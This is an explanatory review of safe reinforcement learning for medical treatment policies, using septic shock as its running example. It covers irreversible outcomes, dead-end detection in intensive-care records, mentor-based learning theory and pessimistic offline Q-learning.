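# Safe policy learning in medicine when patient outcomes cannot be undone

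## Why treatment policies cannot be learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for acting from a numerical score of its results. Its best-known successes came in games such as Go, where a program can lose any number of times without harming anyone. Medical researchers have used the same methods to learn when to start a drug, how much to give, and when to take a patient off a ventilator. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 such studies, mostly from critical care, cancer, behavioural health and endocrinology (which includes diabetes), and found a sharp rise in research since 2020. The standard methods learn from mistakes, but a treatment rule can make mistakes that are permanent. Safe policy learning is the attempt to derive and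 test treatment rules without making those mistakes on patients.

### A patient in septic shock

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the severe form, blood pressure stays too low even after intravenous fluid, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality at over 40%. Besides giving antibiotics, clinicians support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the blood vessels, and vasopressors, chiefly noradrenaline, which tighten them. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while too much can collect in the lungs. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which many hospitals follow, suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient), then vasopressors if blood pressure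 is still low, with frequent reassessment throughout.

A clinician who reviews one such patient every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions, and each one after the first starts from a situation that the earlier ones helped to create.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what is known about the patient at the moment of decision, including blood pressure, age, drugs given so far, and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. The *reward* is the number the learner tries to maximise. The simplest choice is +1 if the patient survives, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step. An *episode* is the course of treatment from the first decision to the last. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, such as a hospital protocol or a particular doctor's habitual way of treating patients.

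*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a much-studied system built on this plan, the AI Clinician. It allows five dose levels of each drug, which gives 25 possible actions. The system divides a stay into four-hour blocks and sorts patients into 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Its training data came from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of over 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

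What the learner maximises is the expected discounted return. In the notation of Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over all the courses that patients might take under the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a survival that the learner scores at the eighteenth decision (t = 17) counts for 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

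To choose between doses, the learner needs a narrower quantity, the *value* or Q-value: the return it can expect after one particular action in one particular state, if it follows the policy from then on. Leave discounting aside and suppose that 80 of 100 patients in a given state survive after the larger dose and 70 after the smaller. The values are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the larger dose wins, even if it makes the next blood-pressure reading look worse. Values at successive steps obey an equation:

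Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

Through this equation the learner can carry the final +1 or −1 back, block by block, to a dose on the first morning.

A policy can be optimal for its reward and still recommend bad treatment if the data or the reward does not represent the patient well. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that an "action" in a hospital record may be an order that nobody carried out, and that a reward for short stays can favour sending people home too early.

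### Exploration and restarts

In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly acts, observes the new state and the reward, and adjusts its policy. It starts with no information about the consequences of its actions, so it must sometimes explore, taking an action other than the one it currently rates highest to find out whether that action is better. A common method is to take the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. For the patient in shock, a random choice from 25 dose combinations could mean getting no vasopressor when blood pressure collapses.

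Trial and error also requires restarts. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the textbook framework assumes a learner can draw a new starting state at any time. Typical implementations run thousands or millions of trials, with a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. Resetting a simulator takes no effort. In robotics, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), a reset requires a scripted routine or a person who puts the robot back by hand.

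In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) compared learners with and without resets. In one task, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table, and any object that falls off the edge is permanently out of reach. As they moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets and stayed at zero for learners with them. They then added a shelf below the edge that caught the objects within reach. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended stuck, so irreversibility, rather than the task's difficulty, caused the failures. Even if every step carries only a 1% chance of a permanent trap, the chance of still being free is 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. In a separate navigation task, one method that plans ahead with a learned model of its world found a policy that avoided the trap entirely,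 but it had already fallen in while exploring.

New patients arrive at a hospital every day, so a program does get new starting states and could in principle learn from one patient to the next. But unlike resetting a simulator, admitting a new patient does not undo the death of the previous one. Hospitals also can't provide the millions of trials that a simulator can.

Doctors experiment on patients in clinical trials, where they seek consent and assign treatments at random when informed opinion is divided over which is better. An untrained learner, however, would have to try options that everyone already believes to be bad. Zhao distinguishes cases by cost and reversibility. A program that sends people low-cost messages may learn cautiously online, whereas a drug or device may require prior evidence and close oversight.

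Most medical work is therefore *offline*, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of past records and tries nothing new. Levine and colleagues call the policy that generated such records the behaviour policy; here it is the way clinicians chose treatments. Offline training does not endanger patients, but the first use of the program can, because an error about a rarely used dose cannot be corrected by trying that dose before the program advises on a patient. Designers respond by penalising actions that the data barely support (pessimism) and by using the records to estimate how the new policy would have performed (off-policy evaluation).

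### Three senses of "cannot be undone"

Death is the plainest case of an outcome that cannot be undone, because no later decision has any effect. Permanent kidney failure is less absolute, since dialysis can keep the patient alive, but the kidneys do not recover. The decisive error may also come well before the death or organ failure. Researchers call a state a *dead-end* if the bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does next, and on the chart it can look the same as other times when the patient is doing badly.

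An earlier choice can also close off a later option without harming anyone at the time. The SCCM guidelines recommend taking blood cultures ideally before the first antibiotic, because the drug can stop bacteria from growing in the sample. Giving the antibiotic first may not harm the patient, but it removes the chance of a reliable culture and perhaps the information needed to switch to a narrower drug two days later. Similarly, doctors can remove some fluid with diuretics, but a patient who has received five litres can no longer have a fluid-sparing first day. The order of treatments matters in slower diseases too. Frommeyer and colleagues note that a treatment with no immediate benefit may, in combination with another, serve a patient better than one that works at once. A learner that grades each dose by the next reading will give up such options because the grade does not reflect their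 loss.

The last sense concerns knowledge. If the patient received half a litre in the first block and lived, no one can observe what would have happened after a litre and a half. Statisticians call the results of the different possible treatments *potential outcomes*, and only one of them ever occurs. A simulator avoids this problem. The software that Shaik and Venkataraman wrote saves the exact state of the simulated world, tries out ways of recovering from it, and then restores that state. With 25 actions at each of 18 decisions, there are more than 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences, and a patient's record contains one. The other outcomes remain unknown whether the patient recovers or dies, and caution at the bedside does not reveal them. Researchers can only compare different patients, and patients who received different treatments usually differed beforehand.

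Many errors are not irreversible in any of these ways, or are only weakly so. If an insulin dose is slightly too small, blood glucose rises for a few hours and the next dose corrects it. By the following day the patient is back in much the same state, so giving a slightly different dose then provides a rough idea of what it would have done the day before. A large overdose of insulin can kill, so whether the error is recoverable depends on its size rather than on the drug. Zhao argues that the evidence required of a system should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of its actions, but adds that a decision about who gets scarce care may be reversible for each person and still build up inequity over years.

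### Why researchers still want learned policies

The amount of fluid given to patients with sepsis varies widely. Smith and Perner (2012), in *Higher vs. lower fluid volume for septic shock*, followed 164 patients in six intensive-care units. The median volume on the first day of shock was 4.0 litres, and the middle half of patients received between 2.3 and 6.3 litres. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, an observational study of 591 emergency patients in 70 hospitals, found a median of 4.2 litres by 24 hours, with the middle half between 3.0 and 5.7. Some of this variation is appropriate. In Smith and Perner's study, the patients who got more fluid had higher lactate, at 3.4 against 2.0 millimoles per litre. But Hjortrup, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Associations of Hospital and Patient Characteristics with Fluid Resuscitation Volumes*, suspect that vague recommendations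 also contribute, and the recommendations are still loose. For patients who still have too little blood flow after receiving 30 millilitres per kilogram, SCCM suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, based on low-certainty evidence.

Trials settle few of these questions because each one compares only a few whole strategies. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, randomised 1,000 patients to early vasopressors with less fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90 (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid in the lungs affected 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group. These results do not show what a clinician should do at hour eight for a patient whose lactate is falling but whose blood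 pressure is not.

The null result also leaves open how much there is to gain from learning a better policy. Some patients may have done better with fluid and others with vasopressors, so that the effects cancelled out. A policy that matched each group to the better treatment would then save lives. But the choice may also have made little difference to anyone, which would leave little to learn.

Researchers can test stepwise rules directly, but the trials are large and slow. The trial in *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* assigned 720 patients to a protocol that tailors fluids and drugs to bedside measurements, including how fast colour returns to pressed skin. Evaluating that one protocol took 86 centres in 19 countries and three years of recruitment.

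Existing practice is not a safe baseline either. Komorowski and colleagues justified their project partly by citing evidence that current use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. Hospitals once used starch solutions to resuscitate patients with sepsis, and SCCM now recommends against them with high certainty. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* describes how international guidelines adopted "early goal-directed therapy", an hour-by-hour protocol with large fluid volumes, after a small trial at a single centre reported a fall in mortality of 16 percentage points. Three large trials and a pooled analysis of 3,723 participants in 138 centres then failed to confirm the benefit.

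Statisticians were studying sequential treatment as *dynamic treatment regimes* before deep learning arrived. Frommeyer and colleagues quote a standard definition of a regime as "a sequence of decision rules, one per stage of intervention". Each rule takes the patient's history up to that stage and returns a treatment. One common method estimates the last rule first and works backwards, choosing each earlier treatment on the assumption that the best later ones will follow. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2024) presents reinforcement learning as a way to find such rules, so the two fields work on largely the same problem. Statisticians have been more explicit about the conditions observational data must meet to support causal conclusions. The recorded treatment must be the one the patient received, every treatment under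 comparison must have had some chance of being chosen, and no unrecorded reason for the choice may also affect the outcome. Zhao cautions that formulating a problem as reinforcement learning does not make these conditions true.

### Kinds of evidence

Zhao's September 2026 survey arranges the evidence for a medical policy as a ladder of six rungs: formulation, identification, estimation, stress testing, prospective study and lifecycle. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. If a policy's reward leaves out kidney damage, for example, a trial of that policy does not correct the omission. The table lists the main kinds of evidence with the nearest rung for each. Mathematical theory has no rung of its own, and neither do experiments in which clinicians respond to advice about simulated or past cases.

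| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Under what assumptions can a learner avoid permanent mistakes? | None |
| Clinical review of the problem's set-up | Do the states, actions and reward match the real decision? | Formulation |
| Checks on hospital records | Do the records contain enough comparable patients who had the proposed treatment? | Identification |
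| Off-policy evaluation | What average outcome would the policy have produced, if the assumptions hold? | Estimation |
| Re-analyses and simulated patients | Does the advantage survive a change in assumptions, patient group or disease model? | Stress testing |
| Experiments with clinicians | Do clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice? | None |
| Silent running and trials in patients | Does the system work on live data, and do patients fare better with it? | Prospective study |
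| Monitoring in routine use | Does the benefit last as patients, staff and practice change? | Lifecycle |

The studies are unevenly spread over these rows. Zhao finds that most work in the field is retrospective, and that papers on acute care commonly use one or two intensive-care databases to learn policies, then compare estimated returns, agreement with clinicians or predicted outcomes.

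## Mathematical results on mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning theory is mostly about *regret*, the total reward a learner loses while learning, compared with a good policy. Every learner loses some reward early on, so the usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of decisions T, which makes the average loss per decision shrink to zero. If regret is √T, for example, a learner loses 10 units of reward over 100 decisions (0.1 per decision) and 1,000 units over a million decisions (0.001 per decision).

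Most guarantees of this kind assume *ergodicity*. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an environment as ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. A program can then recover from any mistake with only a delay, so it can favour whatever it has tried least. The R-MAX algorithm does this by adding a bonus, equal to the largest possible reward, to every action whose effects it does not yet know well. In the septic-shock example, the bonus would go to the dose combinations that clinicians never give. Moldovan and Abbeel object that other researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in problems of practical interest.

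### Two buttons

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a learner cannot ask for help. The learner must press one of two buttons without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0 at every later step, and no later action changes that. Whichever button the learner presses could be the one that gives 0. Avoiding one button is no safer, because the learner must then press the other.

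Over T decisions, the wrong choice leads to a loss of T − 1. Tossing a coin leads to an average loss of (T − 1)/2 in both worlds. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision never shrinks. More computing power does not help, because the first informative observation comes from making the mistake.

Theorists have usually avoided the problem of irreversible mistakes by changing the problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to do this. One is to assume that the environment contains no traps, meaning mistakes the learner cannot recover from. The other is to train in episodes with restarts, which means accepting many fatal mistakes along the way. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious way, which is to measure regret only from the states the learner has reached. Once a mistake has left the learner with only equally poor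 actions, it has no further regret. By this measure, a program that destroyed a patient's kidneys could still score perfectly on its later dialysis decisions.

Nobody treats patients in such complete ignorance. Doctors know some pharmacology, similar doses tend to have similar effects, and hospitals have records. But the example shows that a learner needs some source of information besides its own trials, and the results below differ mainly in what that source is.

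### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the learner explore only where it can probably return. The learner starts with a belief, β, about how the environment might work. Someone may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy with which the learner would, from wherever it then stands, get back to its home state s₀ with probability at least δ:

E over β [ P(reach s₀ from the recall point, using the return policy) ] ≥ δ

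They reject several simpler definitions by counterexample. Listing the safe states and actions is not enough, because the same action can be safe once and unsafe when repeated. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough either. If the route home is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other, a learner that cannot tell the worlds apart may pick the wrong one. A doctor faces the same problem when one of two antidotes will work, the doctor doesn't know which, and there is time to give only one.

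Averaging over the possible worlds also fails. Suppose an antidote either always works in a given patient or never does, with equal probability. The averaged model gives each dose an independent 50% chance of working, so it predicts that repeated doses are almost certain to succeed. In reality, if the first dose fails, every later dose will fail too.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It keeps the safety guarantee but rules out some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain, where the rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and removed 3,214 units of uncertainty about the terrain.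 It removed 7,680 units with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Some caution improved learning because a stuck rover can gather no more information. At δ = 1, which requires certainty of return, the rover could not explore at all.

A later algorithm, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), uses the same idea but starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously. It requires less computation than the earlier approach, but it works only in finite environments where each action has a single fixed result.

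Parts of medicine work like this. The effect of noradrenaline wears off within minutes once the infusion stops, so clinicians can reverse a small increase, and they do adjust the dose in small steps. But the guarantee needs a home state that is worth returning to. A rover can wait on flat ground, whereas a patient in septic shock gets worse if nobody acts, and restoring the condition in which the patient arrived would not count as success. Even where the definition fits, a δ of 0.98 allows 20 patients in every 1,000 to become unable to return to the home state.

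### Dead-ends

For illnesses that progress, it is more useful to ask whether the patient can still recover. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments with many dead-ends, which are states where a bad outcome has become unavoidable even though the learner may keep acting for a long time. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapted the theory to hospital records. They looked for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment, reasoning that it may be possible to tell from records that a dose is dangerous even when it is not possible to tell which dose is best.

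The reward is −1 on death and 0 otherwise, without discounting. A patient's return is therefore −1 or 0, and the expected return is minus the probability of death. Let Q_D(s, a) be the value of treatment a in state s if every later treatment is the best possible. Then −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment, and 1 + Q_D is the highest achievable probability of survival. In a dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1.

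The probability of death has three parts:

−Q_D(s, a) = F + P + M

F is the probability that the patient dies at the very next step, P the probability that the next state is a dead-end, and M the probability of dying later, from a state that was not a dead-end, in spite of the best care. Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to choose a treatment less often the more likely it is to doom the patient: if F + P is at least λ, the policy should choose that treatment with probability no higher than 1 − λ. They prove that one cap achieves this for every λ:

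π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

This follows because the right-hand side equals 1 − F − P − M. Since M cannot be negative, this is at most 1 − λ whenever F + P is at least λ. A learner can therefore apply the rule without a list of the dead-ends.

Suppose that, after a large dose of fluid, 5% of patients in some state die within four hours, 45% enter a dead-end, and another 10% die later despite the best care. Q_D is then −0.60, so a policy may choose that dose at most 40% of the time. If the figures for a smaller dose are 1%, 4% and 10%, Q_D is −0.15 and the policy may choose it at most 85% of the time.

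If these are the only two doses, a policy that always gives the safer one breaks the 85% cap, so a compliant policy must give the dangerous dose to at least 15% of patients. In a dead-end, all the caps are zero, so no policy can comply. The rule makes sense for limiting a program that has to keep trying things, which was its purpose in 2019, but no hospital would apply it literally. Fatemi and colleagues instead used the values to raise warnings.

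### Dead-ends in sepsis records

They used data on 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, the Boston database on which the AI Clinician was trained. The treatments were the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in four-hour blocks. One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state. A second estimated Q_D, and a third estimated a companion value that scores +1 for recovery. They held back 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died for testing.

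In theory, a dead-end has a value of −1. The networks' estimates were far less clear-cut, so Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. They red-flagged a state when its median death value over the 25 treatments fell below −0.25. A red flag therefore means that at least half of the treatments have an estimated death risk of 25% or more, which is far from certain death. They expected the networks to underestimate the risk, so true dead-ends might well score above −1. But the estimates don't distinguish patients in dead-ends from very ill patients who could still survive.

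Red flags were rare among survivors and became more common among patients who died as death approached. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Twenty-four hours before death, the method marked more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also classified 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If both rates apply to the whole test set, the method placed about eight patients who died and five who survived in this category. The five survivors cannot have been in a dead-end.

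Fatemi and colleagues conclude that dead-ends exist in real clinical data, but their evidence equally fits the simpler explanation that the networks learned to recognise patients who were likely to die. Calling a patient's state a dead-end is a claim about every treatment, including those nobody gave, and records contain only what clinicians did. The model also includes only 25 doses, so a patient whom no amount of fluid or noradrenaline could save might still have survived with surgery to drain an abscess.

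The study's definition of death adds to the doubt. Its end point was the last entry in the record when death was imminent, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. One of the notes that Fatemi and colleagues cite as confirming a dead-end records a discussion of moving the patient to "comfort measures only". That decision leads to death whether or not death was already unavoidable.

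Fatemi and colleagues' evidence against particular treatments comes from 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, aligned by the time of the first flag. Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply, and the doses given had much lower values than the five best of the 25 dose options. They suggest that the treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But clinicians also raise doses because a patient is deteriorating, which would produce the same pattern even if the drugs did no harm. The two groups had similar severity scores until the doses rose, but those scores leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

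According to the paper, the networks probably extrapolated to doses with little data because they were trained without the penalties that newer offline methods apply. At the time, nobody had checked the flags at another hospital or with clinicians. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimates a whole distribution for each value, so a warning can depend on the pessimistic end. It used 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later release of records from the same Boston hospital, so it does not show whether the flags work at other hospitals.

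### Asking a mentor

A program that advises a doctor can ask the doctor what to do. In Kosoy's delegative learning, the learner can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. If the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the learner's long-run reward approaches the optimum, so the learner can end up outperforming the advisor. This result relies on the strong assumption that the world is one of a finite number of candidates that the learner can list in advance, each with a finite number of states.

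*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also combines a mentor with Bayesian inference, in which the learner keeps a probability for each possible model of the world. The learner is pessimistic, meaning that it scores each plan by the worst result under any model that remains plausible. Methods of this type need a starting set of models that includes the truth, or something close to it, and a feasible way to update the probabilities. Plaut and colleagues add that any reward guarantees in this line of work count regret only from the states already reached, which leaves out the loss caused by an earlier mistake that cannot be undone.

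Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of possible worlds. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in reality one sees only whether a disaster happened. Its only feedback is the mentor's action when it asks for help. Learning is possible because the paper assumes *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's answer from one case in another lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant.

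In the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of cases is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible cases into many narrow bands, where the right action in one band gives no clue to the right action in the next. A learner that seldom asks has to guess in most bands. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

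The positive theorem therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a family of rules simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took that action. If that case is similar enough, the algorithm takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The simplicity of the rules limits how often the prediction is wrong, and the similarity requirement limits how much risk each error adds. If 50 errors each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.005, or 0.5%. As the number of decisions grows, both the total added risk and the share of cases in which the algorithm asks the mentor go to zero.

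The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. If the learner presses the bad button while the mentor presses the good one, the learner's regret is the full T − 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that average regret still goes to zero, and they know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for environments with infinitely many states.

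Convergence can be very slow when a case takes many dimensions to describe. The bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, over a million decisions the learner would ask at most about 3% of the time with one dimension, and about 86% of the time with the 44 variables in the dead-end study. Lowering the 86% to 10% would take 10⁹⁰ decisions. These are worst-case figures, and a good summary of the patient might need far fewer dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from past data would help a great deal, but they leave this to future work and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

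### Whether a clinician fits the theorems

Plaut and colleagues give a human physician supervising AI doctors as one of their examples. Their mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same state always gets the same answer. But clinicians differ from one another, as the spread in fluid volumes shows, and they change their practice when guidelines change. A clinician may also respond to something the program has no data on, such as the colour of a patient's skin, so two patients with identical records could rightly get different answers.

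The mentor should also be almost always safe, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the system where no such mentor exists. If "catastrophe" means death, their main guarantee is meaningless in septic shock. With mortality at 40%, even an excellent clinician has a 0.6¹⁰⁰ chance of treating 100 patients without a death, which is practically zero, and any program can match that. They also prove a version that adds up the risk of catastrophe from each decision instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding one. This version is still meaningful when some deaths are unavoidable, because it limits the harm that the program adds to the clinician's own results.

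Kosoy's theorem makes a stronger assumption here, that the advisor never takes an unsafe action. No clinician can guarantee that, as the history of starch solutions shows.

Local generalisation depends more on how the program measures similarity than on the clinician. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if two patients differ only in that one is allergic to penicillin, the antibiotic that cures one can kill the other. A suitable measure would place these two patients far apart. The theorem assumes that the learner can compute such distances perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

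Each time the learner asks for help, the mentor must answer before the learner acts. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians give sound answers when a program consults them. Even with a perfect mentor, Plaut's learner never sees outcomes, and the theorem guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the mentor. Researchers want learned policies largely because current practice may be poor, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement on that practice.

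### Harm to the individual

All of these results judge a policy by its average risks or rewards. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a policy that is good on average can leave many individuals worse off than an alternative would have. In their example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the choices leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the share of such choices to a quarter.

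They define harm as an outcome worse than the same patient would have had under a reference treatment. The *harm rate* is the probability of this among patients in a given state, and the learner maximises

outcome − β × harm rate

where β sets how much average benefit to give up for less harm. Since the method changes only the reward, it works with existing offline algorithms.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a new drug and 50% survive without it. The drug may have saved 10% of patients and harmed no one, or it may have saved 50% and killed 40% who would otherwise have lived. Both cases produce the same survival rates, so even a perfect randomised trial could not tell them apart.

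Li and colleagues therefore need more than the usual condition on unrecorded reasons for treatment, which nobody can verify from the records anyway. The analyst must also supply ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, because no data reveal it. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is

Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the treatment, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the treatment be better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations be 2. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

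They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. An ordinary learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5 and ρ at 0, their method reduced the harm rate to 8.1% and the estimated outcome to 5.11. Across all the settings they tried, the outcome fell by 6% to 19%. The harm rate reported for the ordinary policy is the same at all three values of ρ, although by the formula it should change. Apparently they varied the correlation when training the new policies but not when scoring the ordinary one, so the comparison is a weaker test than it looks.

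The definition also compares outcomes one step at a time. A treatment that improves this month's viral load but uses up a drug the patient will need next year counts as harmless when prescribed.

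## Pessimistic learning from hospital records

Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of actions, often produces a poor policy when run unchanged on a hospital's past records, because it favours treatments whose value it has overestimated. Pessimism is meant to correct this.

### Why plain Q-learning goes wrong

Each entry in the records leads from a state s, through an action a, to a reward r and a next state s′. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

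r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target uses the highest estimated value among the possible next decisions. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum tends to select those that are too high.

Suppose that 400 patients in some state received drug A and 320 survived, while 4 received drug B and all survived. Q-learning chooses B because its observed survival rate is 100%, compared with 80% for A. But even if B saves only 60% of patients, it will save all four 13% of the time. Such lucky records become more likely when there are more options. If a hospital has tried each of 20 unusual doses on four patients, and each dose really saves 60%, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 94%.

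The error then spreads backwards, because the score of 1.00 enters the target for every state that leads to this one. Earlier treatments that bring patients to this state therefore also look too good. An online learner would lower its estimate after giving B to more patients, some of whom would die, but an offline learner cannot try B on new patients, so its estimate stays too high.

Neural networks add a second problem, because they estimate a value for every dose, including doses nobody gave. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. They trained two copies of one algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy controlled the robot while the other only learned from the results, and the copy that only learned did much worse in every trial. When they trained the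 algorithm on a million steps from an expert, it soon switched to movements the expert would not have made, because it had overestimated their value.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of patients n grows. With a penalty of 1/√n, drug A scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and drug B scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the choice switches from B to A. B may still be the better drug, but four patients are too few to justify choosing it.

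Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply this to sequences of decisions. Their *pessimistic value iteration* starts at the last step and works back to the first. At each step h it computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + Ê[ V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ] − Γₕ(s, a)

The hats mark estimates from the records, V̂ₕ₊₁ is the value of the best action at the next step, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm clips the result to the range of possible returns and chooses the action with the highest value. The penalty has the opposite sign to the bonus that online learners such as R-MAX add for unfamiliar actions.

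For the guarantee to hold, Γ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. A penalty of 1/√n is too small for that. Even for a single decision, covering the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 doses with 95% confidence requires a penalty of about 2.6/√n, by a standard inequality. With that penalty, drug A scores 0.67 and drug B scores below zero.

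If the penalties are large enough, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σₕ E over π* [ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where V* is the value of the optimal policy π*. In words, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the total penalty that a patient would collect under the optimal policy.

For a single decision, a penalised score never exceeds the true value and is never more than 2Γ below it. The chosen action has the highest penalised score, so its true value is at least the penalised score of the best action. Its true value is therefore at most 2Γ below the best action's true value. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties for bad, rarely used treatments. The proof also works with any other policy in place of the optimal one, so the learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the records cover well.

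In practice, "nearly" can allow a large gap. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used 335,703 recorded steps from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. They defined 200 states and 30 actions, so each state-action combination has an average of 56 observations. With a penalty of 1/√n, the bound over 18 decisions is about 4.8. Certain death and certain survival differ by only 1 on this scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

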